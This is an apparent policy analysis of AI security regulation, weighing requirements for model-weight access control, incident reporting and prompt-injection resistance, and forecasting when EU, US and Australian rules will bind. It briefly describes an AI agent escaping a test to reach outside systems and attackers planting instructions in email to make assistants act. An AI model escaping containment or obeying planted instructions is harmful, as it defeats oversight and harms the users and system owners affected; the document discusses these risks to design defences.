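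The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, adds that developers already know what to do. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, cite investigations showing that longstanding practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face break-in. They want any new law to focus on demonstrated risks and fill gaps in existing law.

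Existing law has several such gaps. The main federal computer crime law punishes intentional or knowing access without permission, but a developer whose agent escapes from a test normally didn't intend such access. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told the hearing that the government could miss many private-sector incidents until it implements a 2022 law on reporting them. Existing law could also become weaker. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy group EPIC, opposes a proposal by some senators to limit technology companies' liability and the states' power to enforce the law.

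The EFF's evidence is also a good argument for requirements. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, write that some of the world's largest technology companies skipped basic precautions and did not detect most of the incidents until long afterwards. These companies had the money and the expertise, so better advice would probably not have helped much. And if old practices would have stopped the break-in, the methods are mature enough to require. Critics can object that a measure such as sandboxing is too new to mandate or too well known to need a mandate, but they can hardly argue both.

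### Three requirements, judged separately

"AI security" covers measures of very different maturity, so a single verdict on early rules would be wrong for some of them.

| | Access control for weights | Incident reporting | Resistance to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies know how to do it? | Yes, except against the most capable states | Yes | Only partly |
| Can an inspector check it? | Yes, from access lists and logs | Partly, since a missing report is hard to spot | Not reliably |
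| What would a badly written rule cost? | Some delay for researchers | Unnecessary reports | False confidence, or a ban on useful products |
| Is it ready to become mandatory? | Yes, for unpublished weights | Yes, with a broad definition | No, but limits on permissions are |

Access control for weights is the easiest case for an early requirement because, as RAND notes, a company can keep its weights in one place. IAPS adds that nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes. A rule could require a register of every copy, a named list of people with access, multi-factor login and a review every six months. An inspector could compare the list with the access logs in an afternoon.

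The rule should not limit how many people can have access. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a limit of a few dozen was necessary or impractical, and any number would have as little evidence behind it as the requirement to change passwords every 90 days. These measures would not stop a leading intelligence service, but they are worth requiring because they would stop a former employee whose login still works.

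**Incident reporting** suits an immature field particularly well, because a company can describe what went wrong before anyone knows how to prevent it. LawAI argues that mandatory reports narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, and that real incidents help settle disagreements about risk. Companies don't always volunteer the information. After a significant breach in 2023, OpenAI decided not to tell the authorities because it believed the attacker had acted alone, with no foreign government involved.

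The difficulty is defining an incident. LawAI finds it far from clear that the Hugging Face break-in triggered any of the three state laws. LawAI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the European Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents that developers must report, but neither those guidelines nor the code of practice is binding. A better law would define incidents in its own text to include any unauthorised access to weights and any case of an agent reaching an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone suffers harm.

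A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. An agent could enter somebody's server in June, and its developer could first read the agent's logs in September and still report on time. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor.

A legal pass mark for resistance to prompt injection would be premature. No known defence reliably stops every injection, and determined attackers can often get past the ones in use. Suppose a law required an assistant to block 99 per cent of attacks in a standard test. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The company selling the assistant could still advertise that it met the legal standard. Attackers would also study the test, so the score would become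 less meaningful each year.

Regulators can limit the damage from attacks on AI assistants. A rule could prohibit an assistant that reads outside email from making payments without a person's approval, and an inspector could test compliance by asking the assistant to make a payment. The rule would be useful even if the assistant obeyed every instruction that attackers planted in an email. It would make some products less convenient, and regulators would have to relax it if much better defences became available.

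### Designs that answer the objections

The usual answer to the fear that early rules will become outdated is to require outcomes and leave the methods to a standard that experts can update. This is sound in principle, but the standard stays current only if somebody has a deadline and a budget for updating it. For example, the chemical plant rules consisted of 18 outcome-based standards, but a 2020 review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade.

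Flexible duties also need a regulator that reads each company's security plan and can reject it. A regulator can manage this for a handful of frontier developers, but for every company with a chatbot, a short prescriptive list would be cheaper and probably more effective.

Tiering requirements by risk eases the burden on small firms. FedRAMP, the US scheme for approving cloud services, divides them into low, moderate and high impact, with stricter controls at each level. For AI, the difficulty is choosing what to measure. A commentary in Tech Policy Press predicts that the rigid definitions and thresholds in New York's RAISE Act will not hold up well as AI advances. This is particularly likely for thresholds based on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. A regulator should be able to adjust the threshold without a new statute.

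Requiring only reporting at first lets lawmakers learn before they prescribe measures. California chose something close to this, following the "trust but verify" principle of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the California law for setting no minimum standard and for letting a company abandon a commitment simply by publishing a new policy. Starting with reporting also gives legislators an excuse to keep collecting evidence instead of setting requirements. A reporting law should therefore set a date by which the regulator must propose minimum measures or explain publicly why none are needed.

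Starting with purchasing rules would let the government test requirements on its own suppliers. Mitch and colleagues rate this approach as middling on security, compliance and burden on industry. They rate a compulsory government standard high on security and compliance, but also the most burdensome. They found too little public data to determine which regimes produce the best security in practice. A purchasing rule is easier to correct than a statute, and protecting a model for one large customer tends to protect it for all customers. But a developer can decline the government's business, and officials who badly want its model may accept weak security to get it.

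FedRAMP has also shown that such a scheme can become backlogged. It took so long to approve new cloud providers that some agencies used services it had not approved. If an AI scheme were as slow, agencies would be using the newest models before their security reviews were finished.

Expiry dates make it easier to accept a rule one isn't sure about, because lawmakers would have to reconsider it later, when it might be outdated. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft House bill from June 2026, puts a three-year limit on its override of state laws, according to Axios.

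A good rule can lapse because legislators are busy or deadlocked. The legal authority for the chemical plant rules expired in 2023, and the agency can no longer enforce them, though the chemicals are as dangerous as before. For AI security, it would be safer to let only the details expire. The regulator would have to renew or replace each named measure and number after, say, three years, while the duty to protect the weights stayed in force.

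## How soon the requirements will bind

Since August 2026, the EU has been able to enforce its requirement to protect the most capable AI models, and most other requirements that are already law will take effect by the end of 2028. US federal and Australian rules are much harder to date because neither legislature has passed them.

### Calendar to 2029

A duty can start before anyone can enforce it, so the table gives the date each duty starts and the date enforcement can begin. The dates for the two congressional proposals assume enactment on 1 July 2027, which would be quick.

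| Status | Duty starts | Duty | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2 August 2025 | EU: protect the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 (2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025) |
| Enacted | 1 January 2026 | California: publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | Same day |
| Enacted | 11 September 2026 | EU: report exploited flaws in digital products | 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's fines begin |
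| Enacted | 1 January 2027 | New York: publish and follow a similar framework | Same day |
| Enacted | 2 December 2027 | EU: secure high-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | Same day, if the country has a working authority |
| Enacted | 11 December 2027 | EU: meet the main security rules for digital products | Same day |
| Enacted | 1 January 2028 | Illinois: publish a framework and hire an auditor every year | Same day |
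| Enacted | 2 August 2028 | EU: secure high-risk AI in regulated products | Same day, with the same condition |
| Enacted | 10 November 2028 | US: hold a CMMC certificate or self-assessment for every defence contract that puts sensitive information on the supplier's systems | Same day, through loss of the contract |
| Announced | 31 December 2026 | US: frontier developers hire external safety auditors | No obvious power to fine |
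| Announced | No date; bill expected in early 2027 | Australia: six duties for frontier developers | No date |
| Ordered by Congress, not yet written | No deadline | Pentagon: AI security conditions for suppliers | When they enter contracts |
| Proposed | 28 December 2027 | FRONTIER Act: officials finish three sets of rules | Depends on the rules |
| Proposed | 1 January 2029 | SAFE AI draft: most duties | Same day |

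The FRONTIER Act date is based on the 180 days after enactment that the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan gives for each set of rules.

An authority with the legal power to act the same day might not use it for years. California's law, for example, gives developers only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, but the attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case yet.

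Dates can also change very late. Governments postponed the EU's high-risk duties and dropped the US AI Diffusion Rule less than a week before companies had to comply. Companies that prepared on time had already spent the money, so some of them will probably delay preparing for the next deadline in case it changes too.

### What connected devices predict

Britain's security code for connected devices took about 20 months to become a European standard, and its AI code took about 11. The device standard took another 46 months to become binding in Britain. The government introduced a bill after about 17 months, Parliament took 12 months to pass it, and manufacturers then had nearly 17 months before their duties began.

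If British rules based on the AI standard of December 2025 also took 46 months, they would bind in October 2029. If the legal stage sped up as much as the standards stage did, it would take about 25 months (46 × 11 ÷ 20), and the rules would bind in January 2028. That date is already unrealistic, because Britain does not appear to have introduced a bill to make the AI standard compulsory. Even if a bill were introduced in January 2027 and then followed the device timetable, the rules would not bind until June 2029.

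The faster standard is weak evidence of how fast a law will follow. ETSI saved time because it had taken a British code through the same process before and changed very little of the text. Ministers still have to decide they want a law and find time for it in Parliament. Australia legislated on devices no faster than Britain did, even though the device standard was already finished.

The device case can suggest what a British law on AI would contain, but not whether Britain will pass one. Britain made only three of its thirteen device guidelines compulsory, and those three were cheap to follow and easy to check. An AI law would probably take a few similar items from the 72 provisions in ETSI's standard, such as providing updates and warning users about known threats. The device case has little bearing on frontier developers, whom Australia plans to regulate separately.

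### Votes and months in Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed expires then. The U.S. Senate's *S. 5616* (2024), a frontier AI bill that Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced on 19 December 2024, expired 15 days later when that Congress ended. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, which leaves a month to pass it. Sponsors can reintroduce expired bills, but the committees have to start again.

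The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, not yet a bill. Its sponsors released the draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Two weeks earlier, Don Beyer said in a release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office that the sponsors were still seeking advice from experts and working with the relevant committees.

Most of the draft's duties would start 18 months after enactment, so if it became law on 1 July 2027, they would take effect on 1 January 2029. President Trump's term ends 19 days later, so his officials would write most of the standards and the next president's officials would enforce them.

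Trump could also veto the bill. Londoño of the Cato Institute expects that any AI legislation will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The seat numbers below come from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

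| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats from January 2027 | At least 259 | 56 |
| Republican seats | At least 173 | 44 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republican votes needed | Up to 290 − 259 = 31 | 67 − 56 = 11 |
| Share of Republicans needed | About 18% | 25% |

Bills are harder to pass in the Senate. Even without a veto, most need 60 votes there to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to join them just to reach a final vote.

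There is some evidence that Republicans would break with the White House on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. But that vote only kept states free to regulate and imposed no requirements on companies. When senators tried to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, Republicans blocked both.

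The annual defence act is a more promising route because presidents rarely veto it. Trump did veto it in December 2020, but Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. If the SAFE provisions went into the act that Congress would normally finish in December 2027, they would bind around June 2029. If Congress had to wait for a new president and passed the law in mid-2029, most duties would start around the end of 2030.

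The November election improved the odds of a federal law. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. They also report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because they want to protect their own committees' authority. A dispute over the panel could easily take up the first half of 2027.

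### How earlier forecasts fared

The state of the standards was a better guide to the AI Act's timetable than official statements were. In July 2025 European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause, probably the most confident forecast made about the Act. Four months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which were then due in August 2026. By then the draft security standard for Article 15 was already late.

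American predictions went out of date even faster. On 10 September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the November election as essentially shut. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

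A pessimistic forecast from 2024 was more accurate. After a Senate committee advanced ten AI bills on 31 July that year, Mondaq's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* called their chances of passing by the end of the year very slim. One of the ten subjects, AI-generated sexual images of people who did not consent, was eventually covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. A year later, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only that act as enacted. The tracker leaves out the AI sections of the defence act, where Congress has put its AI security requirements.

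States pass AI laws much more often. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reported that 21 per cent of the state AI bills active in 2025 had become law (219 of 1,065). The count stopped on 11 August, seven weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so the final share was probably higher. Most of these bills probably had nothing to do with security, so the figure is only a rough guide to the chances of another bill like SB 53. Lau and colleagues also think states may move faster than Congress, because Democrats won full control of six more states in November.

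These cases are too few to show how reliable forecasts are in general, but they justify some suspicion of any date that depends on a legislature acting quickly. That is partly why the ranges below are wide. The ranges are judgements based on the dates and precedents above, not the output of a statistical model.

### Frontier developers

Frontier developers already have binding duties in the EU and California, but it is uncertain when another government will set a minimum level of security for them. Australia will probably be first. Its rules for connected devices took effect about 15 months after their parent act passed in November 2024. If Parliament passes the AI bill in mid-2027 and companies get the same notice, the duties would start in autumn 2028. A reasonable range for the start date is early 2028 to late 2029.

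A US federal minimum, if Congress passes one at all, would probably bind between late 2028 and early 2031. The early date requires a law by about mid-2027, and the late date assumes the law has to wait for the next president. The chance that a federal minimum binds before 2029 is perhaps one in six, because Congress would have to pass a complicated bill within months, with either the president's signature or the support of a quarter of Senate Republicans.

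A serious theft or attack would shorten the wait, though probably by less than people expect. Even after the 2003 blackout, binding cybersecurity standards for the grid took nearly five years. A theft of model weights also has to become public before it can prompt anyone to act. Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would count any unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident, according to the summary from Trahan's office. This would make it much harder for developers to hide a theft from the government.

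Testing could start before standards become binding. A bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department begin standardised evaluations of advanced models within 90 days of enactment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If the bill were enacted on 1 July 2027, evaluations would have to begin by 29 September. The government can act faster against a single company, as it did with the export-control letter to Anthropic, but such a letter doesn't set a standard for other developers.

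Federal override of state laws could delay the requirements or even reverse some progress. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If the override began on 1 July 2027 and covered the Illinois audits, the first audit could slip from January 2028 to July 2030. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework so far but thought the override made it harmful on balance. The SAFE sponsors want a federal minimum that states can exceed, which avoids the problem.

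A lawsuit could have a similar effect in a single state. The Justice Department's task force could ask a court to suspend New York's or Illinois's law while a case continues, and appeals can take years. California's law is less exposed to delay because developers have already published frameworks under it.

### Government suppliers

Defence suppliers that handle sensitive information already have general cybersecurity duties. AI-specific conditions will probably first appear in Pentagon contracts between early 2028 and late 2031, most likely in 2029. They could come as late as 2031 if the AI framework takes as long as the CMMC certification programme did. They could come as early as 2028 if officials extend CMMC instead of building a separate scheme, and if they can use the Pentagon's standard method for assessing AI models, which is due by June 2027.

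The Pentagon can impose AI security requirements without a new statute. It could put them into an individual contract next month if the supplier agreed, and its 2013 clause on protecting technical information was binding from the day it appeared. A theft from a military supplier would therefore probably lead to rules faster in defence contracting than anywhere else. Congress could also speed up the process by using the defence act for fiscal 2028 to add a deadline, which the original order lacks. The incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised close oversight of AI companies and of the government's use of technology.

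Officials who want models quickly have a reason to leave the framework unfinished. A shortage of assessors could also delay the requirements. Checking whether a contractor uses multi-factor login takes ordinary training, but few people can test whether an AI agent could escape its sandbox, and frontier developers want to hire them too. If the framework requires outside assessment from the start, the Pentagon may have to phase it in over several years, as it did with CMMC.

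### High-risk systems

This group has the firmest date. Article 15 is due to apply to new systems for hiring, credit and other listed uses on 2 December 2027, and there is about a four in five chance that this date holds. The security standard should be ready by then, even if it is delayed by several months.

Another postponement would need a new law, and the last one took 250 days from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose a second delay by 27 March 2027. Lawmakers can move faster in an emergency, but if no proposal has appeared by that summer, vendors should assume that the current date will stand.

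A late or unusable standard is the most likely cause of another delay. A shortage of national authorities would be a weaker reason for a second postponement, since governments will have had more than two years beyond their original deadline to set them up. An early standard would not bring the date forward, because the amendment fixed the date. A serious attack on a hiring or credit system probably wouldn't either, though it would make another delay politically difficult.

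Fines will come later. Enforcement of Britain's device law has started slowly, and most EU authorities will be newer and have a harder rule to apply, so the first penalty for breaching Article 15 will probably come in 2029 or 2030. The duties for AI in medical devices and other regulated products start in August 2028, so penalties for breaching them may not come until 2030 or later.

### Ordinary business software

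The main EU date for AI software that a business installs on its own computers is 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's security rules begin to apply. That date has not changed, and it depends less on new AI standards because most of the rules concern ordinary matters such as default settings and updates. There is about a nine in ten chance that the rules will apply on schedule.

A chatbot that customers use only through a website may fall outside the Act, and Britain, Australia and the United States have no comparable general law that covers it. If one of these countries makes part of the ETSI standard compulsory, the rules will probably bind between mid-2029 and 2032. It is about as likely that none of them will do so by then, since a voluntary standard can stay voluntary indefinitely and Australia's current plan focuses on frontier developers.

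A ready standard should help most here. ETSI's text is finished and free to download, so a minister who wanted a quick law could choose a few provisions and skip years of drafting. But ministers lack a reason to act. The theft of a frontier model would put pressure on the company that lost it, not on a shop that rents a chatbot. A prompt injection attack that stole money from thousands of small firms would be more likely to produce rules for everyone. Even then, the rules could take years, as they did after the Mirai attacks.

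Many small firms will face security requirements in contracts long before statutes impose them. A bank or hospital that has to secure its own systems can ask the same of its software suppliers at the next contract renewal, usually within a year or two, without waiting for a legislature or standards committee to agree on what suppliers must do.
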